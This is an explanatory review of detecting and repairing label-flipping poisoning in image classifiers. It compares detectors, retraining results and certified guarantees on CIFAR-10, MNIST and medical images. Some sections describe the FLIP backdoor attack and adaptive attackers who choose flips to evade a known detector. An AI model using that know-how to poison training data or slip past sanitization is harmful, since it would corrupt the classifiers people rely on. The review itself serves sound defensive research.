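Dey and Islam conclude that the feature space decides the outcome and that the choice of detector matters much less. Their figures support the first claim better than the second. No detector worked with the attacked network's features. But with features from the small DINOv2, switching from neighbour disagreement to trimmed class averages raised AUPRC on dog-to-cat flips from 0.35 to 0.73. That gain is larger than the one neighbour disagreement got from the switch to DINOv2.

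Class averages probably did better because the flips were concentrated. The attacker had relabelled 1,416 of the 5,000 dogs, so some flipped dogs would have had several flipped neighbours with the same wrong label. Flips affect an average over thousands of images much less than they affect a small group of neighbours.

The network's loss kept slightly more information about the dog-to-cat flips than its features did. Ranking images by cross-entropy gave an AUPRC of 0.10, compared with 0.05 for neighbour disagreement on the same network's features. Neither method would be much use in practice. To catch 90% of the flips by loss, a defender would also have to flag 29,393 clean images, compared with 2,082 for trimmed class averages with the small DINOv2.

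These results all come from one attack method on CIFAR-10, and DINOv2 handles photographs like CIFAR-10's well. A resampling test found that the gain from frozen features was far larger than chance would explain for these two sets of labels, but it can't show how large the gain would be for random flips or other data.

### Detectors that ignore the labels

Frozen features can make a detector worse. *Activation clustering* splits each class into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious. It uses the labels only to sort images into classes. Among the images labelled "cat" in the dog-to-cat attack, Dey and Islam measured an AUROC of 0.903 with the attacked network's features and 0.122 with DINOv2's frozen features. The second figure is well below chance, so with DINOv2's features the detector tended to rank true cats as more suspicious than the flipped dogs.

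Clustering in DINOv2's feature space split the "cat" class almost evenly, into 47.7% and 52.3%, whereas about 23% of the class had flipped labels. The split evidently followed some other difference between the images. This fits the calculation for k-means, in which the algorithm fails to separate even a concentrated group of mislabeled images if the group lies too close to the rest of the class. Dogs and cats look alike, and many of these photographs would be near the boundary between them.

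In the attacked network's feature space, the flipped dogs seem to form a separate group within "cat", which would explain why clustering could find them when the neighbour test could not. A flipped dog surrounded by other flipped dogs has neighbours with the same label, so its label looks right, but the group is still separate from the true cats. Dey and Islam attribute this structure to the network having learned the trigger. But no training image contains the trigger, so the cause may simply be that the network had to fit these images as exceptions.

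The figure of 0.903 also depends on looking only inside the right class, and a defender wouldn't know which class that is. When applied to every class equally, activation clustering had to flag half the training set to catch 90% of the flips. The exception is therefore more useful for understanding why the neighbour test fails than for deciding to use clustering.

### Classes that overlap

Even with frozen features and the same attack method, some pairs of classes are harder to defend than others. Dey and Islam estimated how hard each pair would be to defend in advance by counting the source-class images for which at most half of the neighbours would disagree with the target label. An attacker could relabel these images without raising the neighbour score above 0.5.

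| Attack | Images that could pass | AUPRC, trimmed class averages |
|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 0 | 0.976 |
| Car to truck | 72 | 0.789 |
| Cat to dog | 82 | 0.786 |
| Dog to cat | 265 | 0.727 |

In CIFAR-10, at least half the neighbours of 265 dog images are cats, while no truck image has mostly deer for neighbours. Detection got worse as the number of such images rose, though four pairs of classes are too few to establish a general rule. Of all 90 ordered pairs of classes, 29 had no such images.

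The count uses the correct labels, so a defender can't compute it exactly on suspect data. It also understates the attacker's options, because flipped images that lie close together make one another's labels look more normal. An attacker who relabels a group of similar dogs may get images past a neighbour test that would each have failed it if relabelled alone.

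## Does removing the flagged images repair the classifier?

A detector ranks or lists suspect images, and the defender must then decide what to do with them. Pickler and colleagues treat finding wrong labels and acting on them as separate steps. They describe three ways to handle the flagged images: delete them, keep them but ignore their labels, or relabel them. Deletion can help even when the detector makes mistakes, because a mislabeled image often harms the classifier more than an extra correctly labeled one helps it.

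The defender can test the repair directly by retraining the classifier on the cleaned data. If the attacker wanted to cause general damage, accuracy on clean test images shows whether the repair worked. A backdoor hardly affects that accuracy, so the defender also has to measure the attack success rate.

### Retraining after a label-only backdoor

Dey and Islam tested this on FLIP, the attack that plants a backdoor by flipping 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels. They deleted the most suspicious images, trained a new ResNet-32 on the rest with the same settings, and averaged their main results over three training runs.

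The detector was the trimmed class-average score on frozen DINOv2 features. A defender wouldn't know how many labels had been flipped, so the number of images to delete was set to the number for which more than half of the nearest neighbours had a different label. That many of the highest-scoring images were then deleted.

They compared this with SPECTRE, the defence that FLIP's designers recommend. SPECTRE uses the poisoned network's features to find unusual images within each class. It estimates each class's centre and spread in a way that a minority of bad images can't distort much. In this comparison, it deleted 20% of every class.

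| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, no defence | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 0.97% |
| Truck to deer, class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, no defence | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

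In the truck-to-deer attack, deleting the images flagged by class averages removed the backdoor and brought accuracy back to nearly the 92.6% reached by a network trained on correct labels. At least 1,481 of the deleted images had correct labels, but losing them did little harm. SPECTRE also stopped the attack, but at least 8,500 of the images it deleted had correct labels, which probably explains much of its lower clean accuracy.

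After the repair in the dog-to-cat attack, the classifier still labeled about a quarter of the dogs with the trigger as cats. Ordinary confusion between dogs and cats accounts for about six percentage points of this. The rates for the car-to-truck and cat-to-dog attacks were almost the same, at 24.6% and 24.4%. Yet clean accuracy after the dog-to-cat repair was within a point of the clean network's, so a defender who checked only clean accuracy would think the classifier was nearly repaired.

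Dey and Islam also counted how many correctly labelled images each detector would delete to catch 90% of the flips. For truck-to-deer flips, the class-average score deleted 69 and SPECTRE deleted 8,555. For dog-to-cat flips, the class-average score deleted 2,082, while SPECTRE never reached 90%, even after deleting half of every class. A defender who knew that the flips were among the images labelled "cat" could use SPECTRE to catch 83% of them, but would also delete 1,739 correctly labelled images.

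Frozen features were also faster to compute. Running the images through the smaller DINOv2 model took about 8% as long as training the classifier, and scoring them took less than a tenth of a second. SPECTRE needs a network trained on the suspect labels before scoring, so the defender has to train twice.

These results come from one preprint, which tested one dataset, one network design and one number of flipped labels. Only one of its two triggers worked properly. Deleting the flagged images completely removed the backdoor for only one of the four pairs of classes, trucks and deer, which are easy to tell apart.

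### When a better detection score leaves a worse classifier

Dey and Islam then gave several detectors the same frozen features and the same budget, so that the retrained classifiers differed only because of which images each detector chose. These are the results for the dog-to-cat attack, with 2,728 images deleted:

| Detector | AUROC | AUPRC | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
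| Neighbour similarity | 0.971 | 0.424 | 90.7% | 56.9% |
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 0.348 | 90.5% | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 90.6% | 67.3% |
| Class averages | 0.951 | 0.673 | 91.7% | 23.0% |
| Trimmed class averages | 0.951 | 0.727 | 92.0% | 25.7% |

A defender who chose a detector by AUROC would pick one of the first three, but the attack succeeded more than twice as often with any of them as with either class-average score. Confident Learning had a higher AUROC than the trimmed class averages, but the attack success rate was 67.3% after removing the images it flagged, compared with 25.7% for the trimmed class averages.

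This is mostly because the defender deletes only the top 5% of the ranking. The trimmed class averages put far more of the flipped dogs in that 5%, which AUPRC reflects. They probably lost AUROC because a few flipped dogs looked so much like cats that they scored zero, as did most of the correctly labelled images.

AUPRC doesn't fully predict attack success after removal either. In the truck-to-deer attack, neighbour disagreement and Confident Learning had similar AUPRCs, 0.614 and 0.584, but the attack success rates after removal were 8.6% and 51.3%. This is probably because FLIP's success rises steeply with the number of flips, from 12.4% at 150 to 54.9% at 300 in the original experiments. Neighbour disagreement caught 91.3% of the 1,500 flips, leaving about 130. A detector that caught 80% would leave 300, enough for the attack to work about half the time.

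For this attack, the number of flips left in the data probably matters more than any average over the ranking. The match is only rough, because the flips a detector misses may be weaker or stronger than the ones the attacker ranked highest.

Dey and Islam also point to smaller reversals, such as the plain class averages leaving slightly less attack success than the trimmed ones. That gap is only 2.7 points and could easily be chance, since three training runs with the trimmed version had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The gap between Confident Learning and the class averages is far too large to be chance.

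### Relabelling, down-weighting and robust training

Dey and Islam tested only deletion. Relabelling would keep more data, but an automatic rule also changes labels that were correct. In the dog-to-cat attack, neighbour disagreement flagged 2,728 images, of which about 1,015 were flips. If a defender gave every flagged image a new label, the roughly 1,700 correct labels among them would become wrong. Adding the 485 flips the detector missed gives about 2,200 wrong labels, more than the attacker created. These wrong labels might do less harm than FLIP's carefully chosen flips, but nobody has tested this by retraining.

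A person who rechecks each flagged image could avoid the problem. An automatic rule can reduce it by relabelling only when most neighbours share the same label. Paudice and colleagues tested different thresholds on the breast cancer data and found that a stricter one repaired less of the damage from an attack, while a looser one slightly lowered accuracy when there was no attack.

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, compared several repairs on MNIST's 1s and 7s. Their deletion method, Curie, clusters the images and removes outliers. The relabelling method is the neighbour vote of Paudice and colleagues. K-LID keeps every image but gives less weight to those whose surroundings in feature space look unusual. The last method, FLORAL, is their own. The table shows test accuracy at the end of training, averaged over five splits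 of the data:

| Method | No flips | 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 99.2% | 97.4% | 92.0% | 74.1% |
| Deletion (Curie) | 99.0% | 97.9% | 97.4% | 82.2% |
| Relabelling | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 79.5% |
| Down-weighting (K-LID) | 98.7% | 97.9% | 94.5% | 71.2% |
| FLORAL | 99.1% | 98.4% | 97.8% | 83.0% |

At a flip rate of 10%, deletion, relabelling and FLORAL work about equally well. Relabelling does the most harm when there is no attack, raising the error from 0.8% to 2.3%, presumably by changing correct labels. Down-weighting helps at 10% but does worse than no defence at 25%. None of the methods really repairs the classifier at 25%, where it still gets about one digit in six wrong even with the best method.

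FLORAL doesn't try to list the wrong labels. It trains an SVM to depend less on any small group of labels. The SVM classifies an image $x$ by a weighted vote of the training images,

$$f(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_j \lambda_j\,\tilde y_j\,k(x, x_j) + b\Big),$$

where $\tilde y_j$ is +1 or −1 depending on the label, $k$ measures how similar two images are, $\lambda_j$ is the weight of training image $j$, and $b$ is a constant. In every round, FLORAL flips the labels of some randomly chosen images among those with the largest weights, adjusts the weights to the altered labels, and repeats.

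With two classes, flipping a wrong label restores the right one, so this procedure also corrects some of the attacker's flips. On a synthetic two-dimensional dataset, it reversed 25% to 35% of them. Bal and colleagues describe a version for more classes, but their MNIST test uses only two.

FLORAL's lead over deletion is small and depends on when accuracy is measured. At a flip rate of 25%, Curie's best accuracy at any point in training was 88.7%, and FLORAL's was 85.3%. The attack in this test chose its flips by the same rule as FLORAL, which probably helped FLORAL. But Bal and colleagues used the true flip rate to set the thresholds for deletion and relabelling, which real defenders couldn't do. They report that FLORAL also held up well against ALFA and the greedy attack of Paudice and colleagues.

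Robust training has to suit the attack. Bal and colleagues also tried a neural network trained to withstand small changes to its input images. At a flip rate of 10%, it ended at 89.4%, compared with 93.0% for an ordinary network. Co-teaching's poor results under BadLabel are another example.

### Attackers who know the detector

In all of these tests except FLORAL's, the attacker ignored the defence. Dey and Islam also tested an attacker who knew which detector the defender would use and avoided flips that the detector would catch.

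The class-average score, previously the best detector, declined the most. In the dog-to-cat attack, it found only 1.4% of the flips, while neighbour disagreement, previously the weaker detector, found 58.5%. That comparison alone is unfair because the attacker designed the flips to evade only the class-average score. But neighbour disagreement was also harder to evade when the attacker targeted it. Under the same limit on suspicion, the attacker could find only 5 suitable flips, compared with 579 when targeting the class-average score.

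Evasion also made the attack much weaker. Without any defence, the evasive dog-to-cat attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the ordinary attack. For truck to deer, an attacker who stayed below the neighbour threshold succeeded 0.2% of the time. So a detector that the attacker knows about can still protect the classifier by ruling out the most effective flips, even if it catches few of the flips the attacker uses.

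Dey and Islam then deleted 5% of the data and retrained, which lowered the success of the evasive attacks by four or five points. Switching to a detector the attacker hadn't planned for didn't help much more. Against flips designed to evade the class averages, neighbour disagreement caught 45.0% of them and the class averages caught 28.4%. After retraining, the attack success rates were 22.2% and 24.2% respectively, too close to tell apart with three runs each.

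They conclude that past some point, catching more flips stops reducing attack success. The evidence comes from two detectors that both missed more than half of the flips, so it doesn't show whether catching 95% would reduce attack success more than catching 45%. In the ordinary truck-to-deer attack, replacing neighbour disagreement with the class averages cut attack success from 8.6% to 0.2%, even though neighbour disagreement had already caught over 90% of the flips.

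Attackers who can add their own examples are harder to stop. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents three attacks that got past detectors based on nearest neighbours, training loss and unusual directions in the data. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the test error from 3% to 24% on a spam email dataset and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. Many older attacks failed against the same detectors because the attacks' designers hadn't accounted for defences.

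These figures are for text, and the attacker could choose the content of the added examples as well as their labels. Someone who can only relabel existing images has fewer options, so the same methods might do less damage on MNIST. The experiment still shows that success against an attacker who ignores the defence is weak evidence of security.

### Guarantees that don't depend on finding the flips

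A *certificate* is a proof that a classifier's answer for a particular test image would stay the same if anyone changed up to $r$ training labels. It holds for any choice of those labels, so even an attacker who knows the defence can't change the answer by flipping $r$ or fewer. The answer can still be wrong, so researchers report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier gets right and whose answers are certified for a given number of flips.

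Rosenfeld and colleagues obtained certificates for label flipping with *randomised smoothing*. Imagine training the classifier a huge number of times, each time after flipping every label at random with probability $q$, and letting the resulting classifiers vote on a test image. If one class wins by a wide margin, a few extra flips by an attacker can't change the result, because the random flips largely drown them out. If the winning class gets a share $p$ of the votes, the answer is safe for any number of flips

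$$r \le \frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

With 99% of the vote, this guarantees that the prediction stays the same despite up to 4 flipped labels at $q = 0.3$ and up to 19 at $q = 0.4$. A more careful calculation roughly doubles such numbers. More random flipping strengthens the guarantee for a given vote share, but it makes the vote closer and the classifier less accurate.

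Rosenfeld and colleagues use a linear classifier whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can calculate a lower bound on $p$ directly, without training all those classifiers. For the digits 1 and 7, they took the image features from a network trained on the other eight digits, so the flipped labels couldn't affect the features.

Smoothing lowers accuracy when there is no attack. On 1s and 7s, the smoothed classifier was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 99.1% for an undefended one, so it made about six times as many mistakes. The benefit is clearer on Dogfish, which has 1,800 training images. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% there against 23 flips per test image, while the same number of flips pushed the undefended classifier below 1%.

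Another method, *partition aggregation*, splits the training set into separate parts, trains one classifier on each and lets them vote. Each flipped label can then affect only one vote. Suppose a defender splits MNIST into 1,200 parts of 50 images, and for some test image 900 classifiers vote "4" and 200 vote "9". Each flip can move at most one vote from "4" to "9", which reduces the 700-vote lead by two, so the answer is safe for 350 flips.

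Both methods give a lower bound, so the classifier may withstand many more flips. An *exact* certificate gives the true limit. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) gave the first exact certificates against label flipping for very wide neural networks and tested them on networks that classify the nodes of a graph. According to *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026), that calculation was practical for only a few hundred labelled examples. The 2026 paper introduced a version fast enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

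The shortcut relies on a known result that an extremely wide network can behave like an SVM. With a strong enough limit on the SVM's weights, every training image gets the same weight whatever its label. The classifier then reduces to a vote of all the training images, each counted by its similarity to the test image. For two classes, the most damaging attack flips the most influential supporting votes first.

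Suppose the training images labelled "7" contribute 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2 to a test image's score, and those labelled "1" contribute −2 and −1. The total is 14, which is positive, so the classifier answers "7". Flipping the first image's label changes its contribution from 5 to −5 and lowers the total to 4. Flipping the second image's label as well lowers the total to −4, and the answer becomes "1". Changing the answer takes at least two flips, so the exact certificate is for one flip.

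Mohgaonkar and colleagues could certify some correct answers on CIFAR-10 against up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues had earlier used randomised smoothing, which kept certified accuracy above guessing only up to 427 flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also found that splitting the data can weaken the guarantee. When they combined exact calculations with partition aggregation on MNIST, half of the correctly classified test images were safe against 356 flips with 12 parts, but against only 82 flips with 1,200 parts. These results depend on how strongly the training limits the weights, and with weak limits more parts could strengthen the guarantee.

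These numbers are still small compared with how many labels attacks in this area change. On MNIST, 356 flips are about 0.6% of the labels, while FLIP changed 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10. A certificate can in principle cover an image with a backdoor trigger, because the proof applies to any input, but the published figures are for ordinary test images.

The exact certificates also hold only for infinitely wide networks. A real network's output gets closer to the SVM's as its layers widen, but never matches it exactly. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe the existing method for networks of ordinary size as too loose to be much use, especially with more than two classes. A defender who trains a standard ResNet therefore has no comparable guarantee.

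## Do results on MNIST carry over to other images?

Results on MNIST carry over only in part. Detectors usually find fewer wrong labels among photographs and medical images than among digits, and the detector that does best on digits is not always the best on other images.

Researchers keep using MNIST because it is small, public and quick to train on, and its labels are almost all correct. In *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets*, Müller and Markert (2019) ran the same detector on many datasets. It took under four minutes on MNIST and 13 minutes on CIFAR-100.

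The digits are also unusually easy to tell apart. LeCun and colleagues list test errors of about 3% to 5% for nearest-neighbour classifiers on MNIST's raw pixels. On CIFAR-10's pixels, the same kind of classifier correctly classifies well under half of the photographs. A detector that flags every image whose label differs from its neighbours' vote will also flag the correctly labelled images that the vote gets wrong. That would be a few thousand images on MNIST, but more than half of CIFAR-10. This is why Paudice and colleagues' neighbour vote repaired classifiers of digits but damaged classifiers of photographs.

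### Wrong labels in MNIST itself

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) looked for label errors already present in ten well-known datasets. Confident Learning flagged 100 of MNIST's 10,000 test images, and five crowd workers reviewed each one. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. Only 15 of the 100 labels were errors by this standard, or 0.15% of the test set. The same procedure confirmed errors in 0.54% of CIFAR-10's test images and about 5.8% of those in CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. These are minimum figures, because nobody checked the images that Confident Learning had not flagged.

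The training images have had less scrutiny. Müller and Markert show four that they consider mislabeled. *Finding Label Issues in Image Classification Datasets* (Lok and Mueller, 2022), a blog post from the company behind a Confident Learning program, reports 149 suspect labels among all 70,000 images. One is a 7 labelled "4", and another image labelled "4" could pass for a 9. The 149 is not a count of errors, because nobody confirmed the full list and 85 of the 100 flagged test images turned out to be correctly labelled.

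If MNIST's training set has the same error rate as its test set, about 90 of its 60,000 labels are wrong. These errors would lower a perfect detector's measured precision to 93% with 1,200 flipped labels, and to just over 99% with 12,000. Treating MNIST as clean is therefore reasonable unless very few labels are flipped.

*Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) assumes that existing errors are negligible in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when at least 10% of the labels are flipped. This assumption is harder to justify for the datasets other than MNIST. More than 5% of the labels in CIFAR-100 may already be wrong. On Fashion-MNIST, Müller and Markert reviewed the 180 training images their detector ranked most suspicious and judged 64 of them mislabeled, mostly confusions among shirts, pullovers, coats and dresses.

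### One method on digits and chest X-rays

Jørgensen and colleagues tried influence functions, which estimate how much each training image contributes to a classifier's mistakes, on MNIST and chest X-rays. For MNIST, they kept only the 11,791 images of 4s and 9s and relabelled a random 20% of the 9s as "4", which flipped about 1,190 labels, or 10% of the total. They trained a network with three convolutional layers and averaged each training image's influence over all the test images that the network got wrong.

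At a threshold of 0.5, the method caught almost 90% of the flips and flagged only 0.40% of the other images. That is about 1,070 flips and 42 false alarms, a precision of 96%. The result is more impressive because 4s and 9s are among the digits people confuse most easily. But Jørgensen and colleagues knew which labels they had flipped when they examined the thresholds, and they had picked this network because flipped labels harmed it more clearly than the other networks they tried.

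The X-rays came from CheXpert. A ResNet-18 already trained on other images was trained to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, and the attack changed 20% of the positive labels to negative. Flipped labels again tended to have higher influence scores, but many correct labels also scored high, so no threshold separated the two groups as cleanly. Jørgensen and colleagues plot the detection rates for CheXpert but don't give a figure comparable to the 90% on MNIST.

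They also examined one misclassified test image from each dataset. All ten of the most harmful training images had flipped labels on MNIST, compared with three of the ten on CheXpert. They argue that three is more than chance would give when 20% of the labels are flipped, but at that rate ten randomly chosen images would include three or more flips about a third of the time. The true rate was probably nearer 10%, since only positive labels changed and the two classes were fairly balanced. At 10%, chance would produce such a result about 7% of the time. One test image is weak evidence, and the scores across the whole training set are better evidence that the method works to some extent on X-rays.

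It's unclear from this experiment whether the images themselves caused the drop, because other things changed too. For the X-rays, Jørgensen and colleagues calculated influence from the network's last layer alone. They suggest this as one cause, and another is that the network may not have learned the X-rays well. CheXpert's existing label errors could also have contributed, since flagging them would count as a false alarm.

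### The same detectors on several datasets

Müller and Markert's comparison is cleaner because they used the same network design for all the colour and greyscale image sets below except the small digits. Their detector trains a network on the suspect labels, with precautions against memorisation, then ranks images by the probability the network gives their assigned class, lowest first. They flipped 3% of the labels and averaged the results of five runs.

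| Dataset | Flips among the top 1% | Share of all flips in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 97% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99% | 90% |
| Small digits (1,797 images of 64 pixels) | 98% | 86% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94% | 67% |
| CIFAR-100, flips only between similar classes | 43% | 31% |

A defender who rechecked only 1% of the images would find CIFAR-10 almost as easy as MNIST. But further down the ranking, the detector misses 28% of the flipped labels in CIFAR-10 and 3% in MNIST. Even among digits, performance falls when there are fewer images and their resolution is lower. Part of the drop on CIFAR-100 may come from labels that were already wrong, which the detector can rank above the planted flips.

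*Assessing the Quality of the Datasets by Identifying Mislabeled Samples* (Pulastya, Nuti and colleagues, 2021) compared Müller and Markert's detector with a new one, AQUAVS. AQUAVS trains a network to compress each image into 100 numbers, then use them to redraw the image and predict its label. An image's suspicion score is the count of those numbers that are unusual for its assigned class. Each cell shows the percentage of images that each detector correctly sorted into mislabeled and clean, with Müller and Markert's detector first and AQUAVS second.

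| Flips | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 98.9 / 98.3 | 97.3 / 95.9 | 92.7 / 90.7 | 92.4 / 85.1 |
| Pair, 20% | 97.9 / 98.2 | 89.3 / 94.1 | 86.2 / 82.4 | 75.2 / 72.2 |
| Symmetric, 40% | 96.1 / 95.5 | 94.1 / 91.5 | 87.9 / 84.8 | 87.4 / 83.5 |
| Pair, 40% | 91.7 / 94.1 | 76.7 / 83.1 | 58.9 / 69.2 | 55.7 / 61.2 |

A detector that accepted every label would score 80% when 20% of labels are flipped and 60% when 40% are flipped. With 20% pair flips on CIFAR-100, both detectors score below 80%.

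Pair flips are harder to detect than symmetric flips on all four datasets, but the difference is much smaller on MNIST. At a 40% flip rate, Müller and Markert's detector scores 4 points lower with pair flips than with symmetric flips on MNIST, and 29 points lower on CIFAR-10. The ranking of the detectors carries over less well. With 20% pair flips, AQUAVS is slightly ahead on MNIST and clearly ahead on Fashion-MNIST, but behind on both CIFAR sets.

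When nearly every method scores close to 100%, small gaps between them mean little. Pulastya and colleagues had this problem when they retrained classifiers on the cleaned data, so they used only 5% of MNIST to make differences between the methods visible.

Detectors can also work well on photographs. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* reports a recall of at least 98% on ImageNet-100 with 40% symmetric flips. The framework uses large modern networks and combines neighbour disagreement, distance to cluster centres and training error. However, symmetric flips are the easiest kind to detect, and the framework's precision on the same photographs was much lower when few labels were wrong.

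### What makes other images harder

Wrong labels in CIFAR-100 are harder to find when the classes involved are similar. When Müller and Markert restricted the flips to related classes, such as roses and tulips, the share they found fell from 67% to 31% on the same photographs. Li and colleagues saw a similar drop with a method that uses a network already trained on the wrong labels. After 40 epochs, the method found 54% of CIFAR-100's errors between unrelated groups of classes and 28% of those within a group.

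Some images have no single right label. In CIFAR-10H, a version of CIFAR-10 with many human labels per image, Li and colleagues found that 62% of the wrong labels were on images for which fewer than 90% of annotators chose the true class, compared with only 10% of the right labels. Random flipping affects images regardless of how ambiguous they are, so on MNIST it mostly gives clear digits obviously wrong labels, which are the easiest errors to find.

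Experts disagree as well. Chaudhry and colleagues cite day-to-day error rates of 3% to 5% among radiologists, and disagreement rates close to 25% on some tasks. The number of errors found in a dataset can therefore depend on the rule reviewers use to judge labels. Müller and Markert kept the given label when in doubt, and found only seven errors among the 150 most suspicious training images in CIFAR-100. Northcutt and colleagues required a majority to support the label, and counted 585 errors among 2,235 flagged test images. In 210 of those cases, the workers could not agree on any answer.

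Uneven class sizes can also cause errors. MNIST has thousands of examples of every digit, but a medical dataset may have only a handful of images of a rare disease. Suppose it has nine, all correctly labelled and similar to one another. Each has at most eight neighbours with the same label, so if a detector looks at 20 neighbours, at least 12 have a different label. The score, which is the fraction with a different label, is then at least 0.6, and a threshold of 0.5 flags the entire class. The adaptive framework avoids this by using the square root of the class size as the number of neighbours, which gives three for this disease and about 77 for an MNIST digit.

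### Encoders and unfamiliar images

A frozen encoder can make photographs almost as easy to classify as digits if it was trained on similar photographs. A nearest-neighbour vote on DINOv2's features classifies about 96% of CIFAR-10's images correctly, roughly the same accuracy as with raw pixels on MNIST. Dey and Islam's success with DINOv2 on CIFAR-10 was therefore in a favourable case, and satellite scenes or X-rays could be much harder.

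Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested five frozen transformer encoders, including DINOv2, on chest X-rays in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*. They altered a tiny region of some images and trained a simple classifier to tell altered from unaltered X-rays using the encoder's single summary vector for each image. Its AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.524, practically chance. When they used only the features from the altered region, the AUROC was close to 1. Those features contained information about the change, but the encoders lost it when they summarised the whole image.

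Muthyala and colleagues did not look for wrong labels, but their results suggest that some would be hard to detect. If an attacker changes "nodule" to "healthy" on an X-ray with one small nodule, the image's summary vector may look much like those of healthy patients, and comparing it with its neighbours or with class averages would be unlikely to expose the wrong label. Even RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on X-rays, lost the small details. Keeping the features of separate regions would help only if the defender knew where to look.

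Choosing an encoder by its results on familiar images is also risky. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, a 2026 study of blood-cell images, compared 15 frozen encoders. It reports macro-F1 scores of at least 0.98 on the dataset used to train the final classifiers, but drops of 34% to 72% on other datasets. The encoder that ranked first on the original dataset ranked tenth on the dataset that differed most from it. A defender who compares images within a single dataset avoids some of this problem, unless that dataset mixes images from several laboratories.

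### What an MNIST experiment can establish

An experiment on MNIST can show that a method works at all. If a detector can't find randomly flipped labels among clear digits, there is little reason to expect it to find them among X-rays. A detector whose encoder was made for photographs or scans is an exception, since it might fail on digits only because they differ from those images.

MNIST is also good for controlled comparisons of attacks, because the experimenter can keep the images, network and flip rate the same and change only how the attacker picks the labels. At Müller and Markert's speed, trying targeted flips for all 90 ordered pairs of digits would take less than six hours. The CleanSight rankings are useful as controlled comparisons, but they come from digits alone, so a defender can't rely on them to choose which of the four detectors to use on photographs.

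To test a detector on other images, researchers can flip labels in the kind of data they care about and then ask experts to check what the detector finds. *Reliable Mislabel Detection for Video Capsule Endoscopy Data* (2026) does this with pictures from a swallowed camera. The researchers first tested their detector on one collection with labels flipped at random, at rates from 1% to 20%. They then ran it on a second collection with no added errors, and three gastroenterologists reviewed 100 of the frames it flagged.
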